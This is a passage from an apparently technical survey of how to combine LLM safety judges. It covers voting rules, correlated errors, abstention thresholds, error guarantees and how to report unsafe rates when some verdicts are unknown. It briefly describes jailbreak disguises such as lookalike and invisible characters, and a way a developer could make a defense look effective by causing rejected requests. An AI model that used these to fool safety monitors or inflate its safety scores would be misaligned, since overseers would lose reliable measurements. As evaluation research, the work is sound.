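At least one function still answered every item, so the gains didn't come from skipping hard cases. With dozens of functions, another can usually answer when one abstains, but this is less certain with three safety judges. Abstention also caused some errors. For example, a comment celebrating a "nice reversal" in two stocks received the label "neutral" because most functions abstained or voted neutral.

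Learned weights helped less consistently. On the financial comments, Dawid–Skene scored 0.641 for label quality, simple majority voting 0.595 and a weighted majority 0.555. On a dataset of user requests, simple majority voting scored highest of the three, at 0.778. In its developers' earlier tests on five applications, Snorkel's learned weights improved accuracy over majority voting by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points. Weights can change the result only where sources disagree, so they make little difference when few sources vote on each item. They also make little difference when very many vote, because the majority is then usually right.

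### What agreement alone can prove

Every method so far needs an assumption about how the judges err. Without one, we can conclude much less, but we still know that two judges who disagree about an output can't both be perfect. If they agree about everything, we learn nothing about their accuracy, because both could be right or both wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds on this asymmetry. Its method checks every possible count of each true label, and raises an alarm if none would let all the judges meet a required accuracy.

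The alarm can work from each judge's totals alone. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, the strictest of three judges marked about 23% of the responses unsafe and the most lenient about 11%. Suppose an evaluator requires every judge to be right on at least 90% of unsafe responses and 90% of safe ones. To meet this requirement, the lenient judge's 11% must include at least 90% of the unsafe responses, so at most 12.2% of all responses can be unsafe. The 77% that the strict judge marked safe must include at least 90% of the safe responses, so at most 85.6% can be safe and at least 14.4% must be unsafe. These limits contradict each other, so at least one judge fails the requirement, though the totals don't show which.

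Unknowns weaken such proofs. If 4 percentage points of the strict judge's 23% "unsafe" rate had come from failed calls that a program stored as "unsafe", the judge could have answered "safe" in all those cases had the calls worked. It might then have called 81% of the responses safe, and the contradiction would disappear.

In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose answer A, answer B or a tie for each. One chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. If both were right on at least 70% of each kind, there could be at most 5 true As, 14 true Bs and 4 true ties. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one grader falls short of 70% on at least one kind. Corrada-Emmanuel states that the alarm already goes off at a required accuracy of 50%, and a companion paper, *Logical Consistency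 Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), puts the limit at about 46%. The counts don't support either figure, because with 7 true As, 13 true Bs and 5 true ties, both graders could have been right on more than half of each kind.

The same kind of algebra can show that judges don't err independently. NTQR's *Tutorial* applies the exact three-judge solution to real classifiers and gets a base rate containing an irrational square root. The true base rate in a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, so the errors can't have been exactly independent. This test is very strict, because chance alone leaves some correlation in almost any sample. An estimate that is below 0, is above 1, or involves the square root of a negative number is a more serious sign of dependence. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) reports that such estimates can occur when the classifiers are sufficiently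 correlated.

### When judges share their mistakes

Dependence is greatest when the panel is three copies of one judge. All three always return the same verdict, so OR, AND and majority voting give the same result. The table shows the share of unsafe outputs, then of safe outputs, that each rule flags on the example panel. In the middle column, the judges act as copies on a random half of the outputs and independently on the rest, so the correlation between any two judges' "unsafe" verdicts is 0.5 within each kind of output.

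| Rule | Independent | Copies half the time | Always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 97.3%, 14.3% | 83.7%, 9.6% | 70%, 5% |
| 2-of-3 majority | 78.4%, 0.7% | 74.2%, 2.9% | 70%, 5% |
| AND | 34.3%, 0.01% | 52.2%, 2.5% | 70%, 5% |

Dependence takes away what each rule is good at. OR catches fewer unsafe outputs, and AND no longer prevents nearly all false alarms.

A weighted vote that ignores dependence between judges becomes overconfident because it counts the same evidence several times. At a base rate of 5%, it gives a 99% chance of harm after three copied "unsafe" verdicts, when the correct figure is 42%. After three copied "unknown" verdicts, it gives 77% instead of 17%.

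Copies also distort the estimates of reliability. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies with an accuracy of 70%, and judge 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 3 on 66% of outputs. The formula for three judges then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for the copies and 66% for judge 3. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which five labeling functions are copies that are right half the time and five others are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 50% for the independent ones. Snorkel can reduce this problem by searching for pairs that agree suspiciously often and including their dependence in its model.

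Real judges fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety. They used the same formula for effective votes as Kohli:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
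| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.27 | 3.0 | 66.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three strongest judges came from different companies but were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was less accurate than the three judges were on average. The mixed panel did best here. On a more general set of comparisons, the same three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56.

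It is unclear how much choosing judges from different model families helps. On the general comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product labels with 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, found a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still outperformed each judge alone.

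Low agreement doesn't show that judges are independent. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, agreement between pairs of safety judges ranged from 0.03 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. StrongREJECT, which measures how far a response complies with a harmful request, differed systematically from the Llama Guard models, which classify types of harm. Judges with different definitions of harm can disagree often and still miss the same dangerous outputs.

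Better weights can't recover most of the accuracy that a panel loses to shared errors. All nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case, and no set of positive weights can correct a unanimous mistake. Kohli tried both Dawid–Skene and weights based on the judges' true accuracies, and neither recovered more than 11% of the loss.

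Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their experiments, to measure each judge's accuracy and the mistakes the judges share. Such a check may show that one judge should decide alone. On one of Kohli's other datasets, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel of nine.

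## Panels that decline to decide

Even with better weights, the evidence on some outputs is balanced, and either definite verdict would often be wrong. The panel can then return "unknown", usually so that a person can read the output. The "unknowns" discussed so far mostly came from individual judges, and the rule had to process them. Here "unknown" is the panel's own verdict, which it can return even when every judge has given a definite answer.

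### When abstaining is cheapest

The standard rule for this choice is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Let *p* be the probability that an output is unsafe, *M* the cost of a miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *A* the cost of abstaining, for instance a reviewer's time. The expected costs of the three verdicts are:

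- "Safe": *pM*
- "Unsafe": (1 − *p*)*F*
- "Unknown": *A*

Abstaining is cheaper than "safe" if *p* is above *A*/*M*, and cheaper than "unsafe" if *p* is below 1 − *A*/*F*. The panel should therefore abstain when

*A*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *A*/*F*

If the loss is 10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for an abstention, the band runs from 2% to 80%. If the loss for abstaining were more than *MF*/(*M* + *F*), which is 0.91 here, the band would be empty and the panel should always decide. When both errors have a loss of 1, the band runs from *A* to 1 − *A*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule requires only the probability's position relative to the two limits, not its exact value. If the upper limit is 0.8, the decision is the same whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

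With the 2% to 80% band and a base rate of 5%, the example panel would decide as follows:

| Judges' verdicts | Chance of harm | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| three unsafe, or two unsafe and one unknown | 98–99% | unsafe |
| one unsafe, two unknown | 92% | unsafe |
| three unknown | 77% | unknown |
| two unsafe, one safe | 53% | unknown |
| one of each | 25% | unknown |
| two unknown, one safe | 9% | unknown |
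| one unsafe, two safe | 0.9% | safe |
| one unknown, two safe | 0.3% | safe |
| three safe | under 0.01% | safe |

The panel abstains when all three judges decide and split two to one for "unsafe", but it returns "unsafe" when two judges abstain. In 1,000 outputs it abstains on about 38, 13 of which are unsafe. Its expected loss is 22.5, compared with 40.2 for the best rule that always decides.

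The penalty for abstaining can also depend on whether the output is safe. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives the limits for that case. For example, if users can see an output while it waits for review, the penalty for abstaining on an unsafe one might be 1 instead of 0.2. The upper limit then falls from 80% to 44%, so the panel should flag an output immediately if the judges vote two to one for "unsafe".

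All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Two numbers describe a panel that may abstain. Coverage is the share of outputs on which it gives a definite verdict. The error rate among decided cases is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. If the panel abstains more readily, coverage falls, and so does the error rate if the panel's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Plotting one number against the other gives the coverage and error curve. These are four points on the example panel's curve, at a base rate of 5% and with both errors equally bad:

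| Panel abstains if its chance of error exceeds | Coverage | Error rate among decided cases | Unsafe outputs decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (never) | 100% | 1.36% | 100% |
| 10% | 96.9% | 0.29% | 76.1% |
| 1% | 94.2% | 0.16% | 37.1% |
| 0.5% | 80.8% | 0.04% | 0.7% |

Abstaining on the most doubtful 3% of outputs cuts the error rate by almost four fifths. But in the last row, the panel never answers "unsafe", because only its "safe" verdicts are certain enough. Its error rate looks excellent even though it abstains on nearly every unsafe output. An evaluator who publishes such a curve should also report coverage separately for safe and unsafe outputs, as far as labels allow.

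Chow showed how to calculate the error rate from the abstention rate alone. If the evaluator raises the limit from 9% to 10%, each newly decided output has a 9% to 10% chance of being wrong, so the evaluator can estimate the added errors from the number of new decisions. This needs no labels, but again it needs correct probabilities.

Safety judges are often overconfident. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six open-weight language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. On average the models were 94% confident and 74% right. Hu then ranked each model's verdicts by confidence, measured as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, and set aside the least confident ones as if for human review. With half set aside, the average error rate was 15% on the remaining verdicts, compared with 26% on all of them.

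| Model | Error, all verdicts | Error, most confident 80% | Error, most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Abstention also helped the weakest models, but they still made many errors. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items and was still wrong on a quarter of its most confident verdicts. These are small, older models, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

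Hu corrected most of the overconfidence by fitting one number per model, which cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction shrinks all of a model's confidence scores but keeps them in the same order, so the table above would not change. It matters for Chow's rule, because the rule's limits are probabilities, but not for an evaluator who sends the least confident half to people.

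### Abstaining when judges disagree

The simplest abstention rule lets a panel decide only if all its judges give the same definite verdict. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) reviews the theory behind this rule. Suppose one judge is always right, but the evaluator doesn't know which. A unanimous verdict then can't be wrong. No other rule can decide more outputs without risking an error, because any verdict on a split panel contradicts at least one judge, and that judge might be the one that is always right.

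Real panels have no perfect judge. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Unanimity is also expensive, and its cost falls unevenly. On the example panel it decides 73% of safe outputs but only 34% of unsafe ones, because three judges agree on "safe" with probability 0.90³ and on "unsafe" with probability 0.70³. With five judges the figures would be 59% and 17%. For 1,000 outputs, 50 of them unsafe:

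| Rule | Decided | Unsafe among decided | Undecided | Unsafe among undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 710 | 17 | 290 | 33 |
| Chow's rule, band from 2% to 80% | 962 | 37 | 38 | 13 |

Unanimity leaves two thirds of the unsafe outputs undecided, so an unsafe rate computed over the decided outputs alone would be too low. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) offers a remedy by capping the abstention rate separately for each class. If the cap for unsafe outputs were 30%, Chow's rule would meet it here and unanimity would not.

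Abstentions can also cluster by safety criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that judges disagreed more on some criteria than on others. A panel that abstains when its judges disagree will therefore send people many outputs on some criteria and few on others. The judges may still be wrong on the criteria where they rarely disagree.

### Abstaining on a narrow margin

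A panel can instead use a margin rule, abstaining when the weighted score is close to the cutoff. On the Bayes' rule score, the band from 2% to 80% runs from −3.89 to +1.39. Unanimity leaves 290 outputs undecided. Of these, 232 have two "safe" verdicts and one "unsafe" or "unknown", and only about one of the 232 is unsafe. The margin rule calls all 232 safe, so it avoids most of unanimity's abstentions.

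Allowing a learner one mistake can greatly reduce how often it abstains. Balsubramani describes a learner with 100 candidate classifiers, one of them perfect. After each item, it finds out the right answer and discards the candidates that were wrong. If it must never make a mistake, it can decide only when the remaining candidates agree, so it may abstain up to 99 times. If it is allowed one mistake, it can also decide when the minority is small enough, and it abstains at most 20 times.

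A vote margin that works on one set of cases may fail on the next. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had a panel of language models predict which version of a product would win a randomized experiment. Deciding only when the vote margin was wide seemed to isolate the cases that the panel could predict. The paper then tested this on new cases, under a plan fixed in advance, and presents the result as an example of how easily such gains fail to transfer. Evaluators should likewise choose the margin on one set of labeled outputs and measure its effect on another.

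### Abstaining when one judge contradicts itself

The third trigger works with a single judge. The evaluator asks the judge about the same output several times and accepts the verdict only if the answers agree. Repeating an identical prompt reveals little, however, because a judge can give the same answer each time and still change its verdict when an irrelevant detail changes.

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) tested how consistently seven judges make decisions, as part of a study of how irrelevant details affect security results. They gave each judge the policy, the conversation and an action proposed by an AI agent, for 98 actions in total. The judge could allow the action, block it or ask the user. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, no judge changed its decision on more than four actions. When they changed only the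 order of the evidence, six judges changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the most stable judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. For the three most stable judges, every change was between allowing and blocking.

Bounite and Iklassov then combined three shuffled presentations into one decision. To see whether this helped, they repeatedly drew two separate sets of three presentations and counted a contradiction if both sets produced definite but different decisions.

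| Judge | Contradictions, asked once | Contradictions, majority of three | Contradictions, all three agree | Abstentions, all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% | 1% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% | 1% | 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% | 2% | 57% |
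| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% | 1% | 65% |

Requiring all three answers to agree cut contradictions from 3–47% of the actions to 0–2%, but it led to abstention on 5–65%. That may be acceptable for the three most stable judges, although people would have to make more than a third of the decisions for the other four. Majority voting almost never leads to abstention, but it leaves many of the contradictions.

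Always sorting the evidence the same way would also make a judge consistent, at a third of the cost. But on 2% to 48% of the actions, depending on the judge, the decision would differ from the one most other orders produce, and the evaluator would get no warning. Shuffling provides that warning through abstentions.

The actions weren't labelled with correct answers, so the experiment measured only consistency. A judge that allowed everything would never contradict itself or abstain. Hu's study also offers some evidence that self-agreement is a poor guide to correctness. For all six models, agreement among five sampled answers was worse at picking out errors than the model's own probability. Those answers came from the same prompt, so agreement across shuffled evidence might be a better guide, but neither study tested that.

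### When every judge is sure and wrong

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain: ambiguity, where the model can't reliably tell the classes apart, and novelty, where the item is unlike anything in the training data. Disagreement, narrow margins and self-contradiction mainly detect ambiguity. A new kind of attack might produce outputs that every judge labels safe with high confidence, and none of the three triggers would make the panel abstain.

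Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate novelty filter that checks each item before it reaches the model. A safety panel could use one to set aside outputs unlike those used to evaluate the judges, such as outputs in another language. Such a filter can work with any judge, but it can't learn from the judge's mistakes.

### A guaranteed limit on errors

Some methods offer a guarantee instead of a rule of thumb. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the evaluator picks a maximum error rate for decided cases, and the method aims to stay below it with 95% confidence. For a single judge it works like this:

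1. Collect calibration cases with known correct verdicts.
2. Record the judge's verdict and its uncertainty on each case.
3. For every possible uncertainty cutoff, count how many cases the judge would decide and how many of those verdicts are wrong.
4. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence.
5. Use the cutoff that decides the most cases while keeping this limit below the chosen maximum.

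If the judge makes no mistakes on *n* decided cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The evaluator therefore needs at least 59 decided cases with no mistakes to bring this limit below 5%, and at least 299 to bring it below 1%.

The full method has two cutoffs for uncertainty. If the judge exceeds the first, it searches the web and tries again. If it then exceeds the second, it abstains. The paper tested this on factual questions, not safety. With a maximum error rate of 20%, one judge decided 7% of the cases in one dataset without searching and 82% with searching. With a maximum of 5%, no judge in the main tests decided more than 21% of any dataset. The share of cases decided also depends on how the method measures uncertainty. At the same 5% maximum, a measure trained to predict whether the judge's verdict was correct raised one judge's share on one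 dataset from 0% to 71%.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration labels are right and later cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. A new judge, task or tested model requires a new calibration. The proof also covers only cutoffs fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs of cutoffs for the best one. Correcting for this search cuts coverage from 82% to 5%. The correction is stricter than necessary, and observed error rates stayed within the maximum without it, but the higher coverage figures lack the full guarantee.

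In safety testing, attackers invent new methods, so later outputs may not resemble the calibration cases. The guarantee also limits misses and false alarms combined, so if 4% of outputs are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe meets a 5% error limit. An evaluator could limit misses by calibrating on unsafe outputs alone, but would need enough of them. The test by Wan and colleagues contained 48 unsafe outputs, and even if a judge caught them all, the evaluator could only guarantee a miss rate below about 6%.

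### What human review repairs

Human review works best when the output is complete, the policy is clear and the judges failed because of a problem on their side, such as a refusal or a misreading. It helps less when the output is truncated or the policy has a gap, because a person can't resolve those cases any better than another judge could.

The loss of 0.2 per abstention did not include reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers are right on 80% of the outputs that the example panel sends them, the expected loss per 1,000 outputs rises from 22.5 to 52.7, which is worse than the 40.2 for never abstaining. With this band, review is better than never abstaining only if reviewers are right at least 88% of the time.

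In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two AI judges rated 80 examples, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. One person's verdict is therefore a weak reference, though this result doesn't show that the judges are more accurate than people. Agreement would probably be lower on the outputs that a panel can't decide. A second reviewer helps to show which human verdicts are unreliable.

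Review also cannot correct errors on outputs that never reach a person. Even with perfect reviewers, the example panel under Chow's rule would miss 2.8% of unsafe outputs, because it confidently labels them safe. Requiring unanimity would lower this rate to 0.1%, but people would have to read 290 of every 1,000 outputs instead of 38.

Auditing decided cases can find some of these errors. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests systems in which people and AI agents work together. Human reviewers check a stratified sample (one drawn separately from different groups) of its judge's verdicts. Two reviewers label each item independently using the judge's rubric, and a third settles disagreements.

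When errors are rare, it matters which groups of outputs the evaluator audits. Under Chow's rule, about 0.15% of the outputs that the example panel calls safe are unsafe, so a random audit of 100 of them has a 14% chance of including at least one miss. If the evaluator draws all 100 from outputs with one "unsafe" and two "safe" verdicts, the chance rises to 60%.

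## Reporting the unsafe rate when some verdicts are unknown

Even after retries and human review, a test can end with some outputs still unknown. The evaluator then has to decide how to count them in the published unsafe rate. Suppose *N* outputs receive *U* "unsafe", *K* "unknown" and *S* "safe" final verdicts. The last column of the table below applies the usual options to the example panel under the unanimity rule, at a base rate of 5%. For 1,000 outputs, that panel returns about 17 "unsafe", 290 "unknown" and 693 "safe" verdicts.

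| Treatment of unknowns | Reported rate | Example panel, unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | *U*/*N* | 1.7% |
| Drop them | *U*/(*U* + *S*) | 2.4% |
| Count them as unsafe | (*U* + *K*)/*N* | 30.7% |
| Report an interval | *U*/*N* to (*U* + *K*)/*N* | 1.7% to 30.7% |

None of the three single figures equals the true rate of 5%, but the interval contains it. The ends of the interval are called worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski developed the theory behind them for problems such as surveys that some people don't answer. The interval requires no assumption about the unknown outputs, so it is wide when there are many of them. Its width is *K*/*N*, or 29 percentage points here.

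Unlike a confidence interval, worst-case bounds don't narrow as more outputs are tested if the share of unknowns stays the same. The bounds also rely on every definite verdict being correct. That is nearly true of this panel under unanimity, but many real judges would need a separate correction for their errors.

### When dropping gives the right answer

Dropping the unknowns amounts to assuming that they are unsafe exactly as often as the decided outputs. The result therefore always lies inside the interval, but it can be far from the truth. If every definite verdict is correct, the error depends only on coverage:

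odds after dropping = true odds × (coverage on unsafe outputs / coverage on safe outputs)

Dropping unknown verdicts leaves the unsafe rate unbiased when coverage is the same for unsafe and safe outputs. Under unanimity, the example panel decides 34.4% of unsafe outputs and 72.9% of safe ones, a ratio of 0.47. Multiplying the true odds of 1 to 19 by this ratio gives about 1 to 40, which is the 2.4% in the table.

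High overall coverage doesn't prevent this bias. A judge that decides 95% of outputs could give an unsafe rate of 0% if the other 5% were the unsafe ones, while a judge that crashes at random on half of all outputs still gives an unbiased rate, though with more sampling error. Evaluators need to know why verdicts are missing. Dropping unknown verdicts is usually reasonable for server errors, but not for truncated answers or for refusals triggered by the output.

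### Narrowing the interval

An evaluator can narrow the interval with a weaker assumption than dropping the unknowns requires. If the unknowns are at least as likely to be unsafe as the decided outputs, the true unsafe rate can't be below the rate among the decided outputs. For the example panel, this raises the lower end from 1.7% to 2.4%. The upper end stays at 30.7%, so the interval narrows only slightly.

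Reading a random sample of the unknowns helps much more. About 11% of the panel's 290 unknowns are unsafe, so a reviewer who reads 100 of them should find about 11 unsafe outputs. The evaluator can then estimate the unsafe rate as (17 + 0.11 × 290)/1,000, or 4.9%. With a sample of this size, the estimate would usually fall between 3% and 7%. This method works only for cases that people can settle.

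### Failed runs that look safe

Some benchmarks have no third verdict. Agent Security Bench (ASB) offers an AI agent a malicious tool and records each attack as either a success or a failure. Bounite and Iklassov examined four runs in which the server rejected all 1,600 requests because the tested models' message format didn't allow the two opening system messages that ASB sends. ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run, although no request had reached a model.

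A defense can cause the same failure in some cases. ASB's delimiters defense puts markers around the user's task. With this defense, 64 to 71 of 400 cases were rejected because of Mistral-Nemo-12B's message format, compared with 4 without it. ASB counted the rejected cases as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, close to the undefended agent's 30.5%. Bounite and Iklassov gave such cases a third verdict, "inconclusive", and compared the 320 cases that had reached the model in every run. On those cases, the defense raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

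The correction shows that ASB's comparison was misleading, but it doesn't establish that the defense is harmful. In one of the defended runs, 120 attacks succeeded, 209 failed and 71 were inconclusive:

| Treatment of the 71 cases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failed attacks | 30.0% |
| Drop | 36.5% |
| Count as successful attacks | 47.8% |

The undefended agent had only four rejected cases, so its interval runs from 30.5% to 31.5%. This lies inside the defended agent's interval of 30.0% to 47.8%, so across all 400 cases the defense could have lowered the unsafe rate slightly or raised it a lot. The increase on the 320 shared cases also failed the paper's strictest test, which checks whether irrelevant details of the setup could explain an effect. Five other effects in the study passed that test and remained even when the inconclusive cases were counted in the least favorable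 way.

Scoring failures as safe also creates a bad incentive. Bounite and Iklassov point out that a developer could make a defense look effective by having it trigger rejected requests. A third verdict removes this advantage only if the failure appears in the record, and for some truncated runs it doesn't.

If an agent receives the request and takes no action, the run is conclusive because the attack has failed. But the defense may just have stopped the agent from working. With a defense that wraps a warning around the task, Mistral-Nemo-12B made no tool call in 59.2% of cases, and 69% of the attacks that the defense stopped ended without a tool call. Bounite and Iklassov therefore recommend reporting how often the agent acts, along with the share of inconclusive cases.

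In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested 82 models from 24 providers with 2,622 prompts and deliberately counted provider blocks, API errors and empty responses as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a jailbreak success rate of 0.000, but it mostly returned short content-filter blocks, so they didn't use it as a source of example refusals.

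A block is a safe outcome only for someone who will use the model through the same provider and filter. An API error isn't evidence of safety. The errors probably had little effect in this study, because the researchers left models with more than 50 of them out of their predictions of attack success, and 50 errors in 2,622 prompts can lower a rate by at most 1.9 percentage points. The rates from the study's two judges, a keyword rule and a language model, were highly correlated, but this doesn't support the study's treatment of failures, because both judges treated them the same way.

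### Echoed responses, scored three ways

Unknowns can distort a comparison between two rates even more than they distort a single rate. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised requests by changing their characters, for example replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes. They sent 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to each model and subtracted the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones. A large gap means the model reacts to the harm, and a gap near zero means it reacts mainly to the strange text.

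Many responses only repeated the disguised request. An echo adds nothing harmful, so an unsafe rate would count it as safe. But this study measured refusals, and an echo doesn't show whether the model recognized the request as harmful. The paper reports the gap with echoes dropped, counted as refusals, and counted as non-refusals. These are the results for the final version of the open model Tülu 3. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the smallest and largest gaps possible when each echo can be treated differently.

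| Disguise | Echoes, harmful and harmless | Dropped | As refusals | As non-refusals | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 2 and 6 | +0.45 | +0.42 | +0.46 | +0.40 to +0.48 |
| Full-width characters | 78 and 75 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.72 to +0.81 |
| Invisible characters inserted | 67 and 74 | +0.69 | +0.17 | +0.24 | −0.50 to +0.91 |

With lookalike letters there are few echoes, so how they are treated hardly matters. With invisible characters, the gap ranges from +0.17 to +0.69 depending on the treatment. Dropping the echoes gives a much larger gap than either recoding, because both recodings add a large block of identical answers to each group, which dilutes the difference among the remaining responses. With a single rate, dropping always gives a result between the two recodings.

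The two recodings also understate the uncertainty. With full-width characters, their results differ by only 0.03, but the worst-case bounds cover most of the possible range. The recodings treat echoes the same way in both groups, whereas the bounds also cover cases where echoes of harmful requests were mostly refusals and echoes of harmless ones were not. An evaluator who wants to show that a comparison is robust should therefore vary the treatment of echoes separately in each group.

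Zhang and colleagues handle this by withholding any result where removing the echoes moves the gap by more than half the width of its confidence interval. Four of the nine results for Tülu 3's training stages failed this check. They disclose that the check is itself biased, since it discards large gaps slightly more often than small ones.

The paper also lists twelve faults in how such experiments measure refusal, six of which made models look safer. One was the echo problem, in which the judge's instructions told it to count echoes as refusals. In another, a program stored "not measured" as "false". Zhang and colleagues argue that faults tend to err in this direction because a broken safety test usually reports that no attack succeeded, and people don't look for bugs when the result is reassuring. The one clear exception was their yes-or-no attack judge, which flagged 61% to 70% of responses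 to plain, harmless requests and so would make models look worse.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

A judge can also return a middle label by design. Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard answers "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Its developers had few examples of controversial content, so they created the label from disagreements between models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure:

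1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Train two models on the first half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one is strict and the other loose.
3. Have both models label the second half, and mark an item "controversial" if they disagree.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The developers then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to reduce labeling errors. They intended the label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or opinion, but their procedure finds items whose verdict changes with the mix of training examples. The two groups probably overlap, but a model's verdict can also change on an item that informed people would agree on.

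Users can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. These are the F1 scores of the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on English prompts, where 100 is perfect:

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
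| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict mode is 15 points better on Aegis, and loose mode is more than 12 points better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, probably because the line between safe and unsafe differs across the benchmarks. The right way to recode depends on whose policy the evaluator wants to apply.

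The report's headline average is 90.0, higher than either column's average, because it uses the better-scoring mode for each benchmark. This choice affects the ranking because a rival guard model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averages 87.0 on the same benchmarks, below the headline figure but above Qwen3Guard's average in either fixed mode. The Qwen Team discloses the method in a note to the table. One defense of it is that a user who knows the applicable policy can pick the suitable mode in advance, but the Qwen Team picked the modes by their scores, and the rival models had no second setting to choose from.

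*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) scored the two modes of the same Qwen3Guard model separately and got averages of 83.9 and 84.3, against 85.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. All three averages are lower here partly because the paper left out HarmBench, on which all three score highly. Wang and Li also object that a "controversial" label raises the cost of human review and that users can only accept or reject the whole group. Their own guard model, which competes with Qwen3Guard, gives a probability of "unsafe" and lets the user set the cutoff. This allows finer adjustments, but someone still has to decide where borderline content belongs.

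The choice of mode matters less for responses than for prompts. On the four English response benchmarks that Wang and Li report, the two modes of the 8-billion-parameter model differ by at most 6.3 points. An evaluator can report the unsafe rate under both modes. Loose mode gives *U*/*N* and strict mode gives (*U* + *K*)/*N*, which are the two ends of the worst-case interval.

### When the middle label means "partly harmful"

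A middle label can change the reported rate even more when it covers most of the flagged outputs. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran 250 attack prompts on each of seven open-weight models. Their judge labeled each response "harmful", "partial", "refusal" or "confused", where "partial" meant some harmful content with heavy caveats or missing detail. The overall attack success rate is 2.6% if only "harmful" counts as a success and 29.1% if "partial" counts too. For Mistral-7B, the rate rises from 8.8% to 62.0%.

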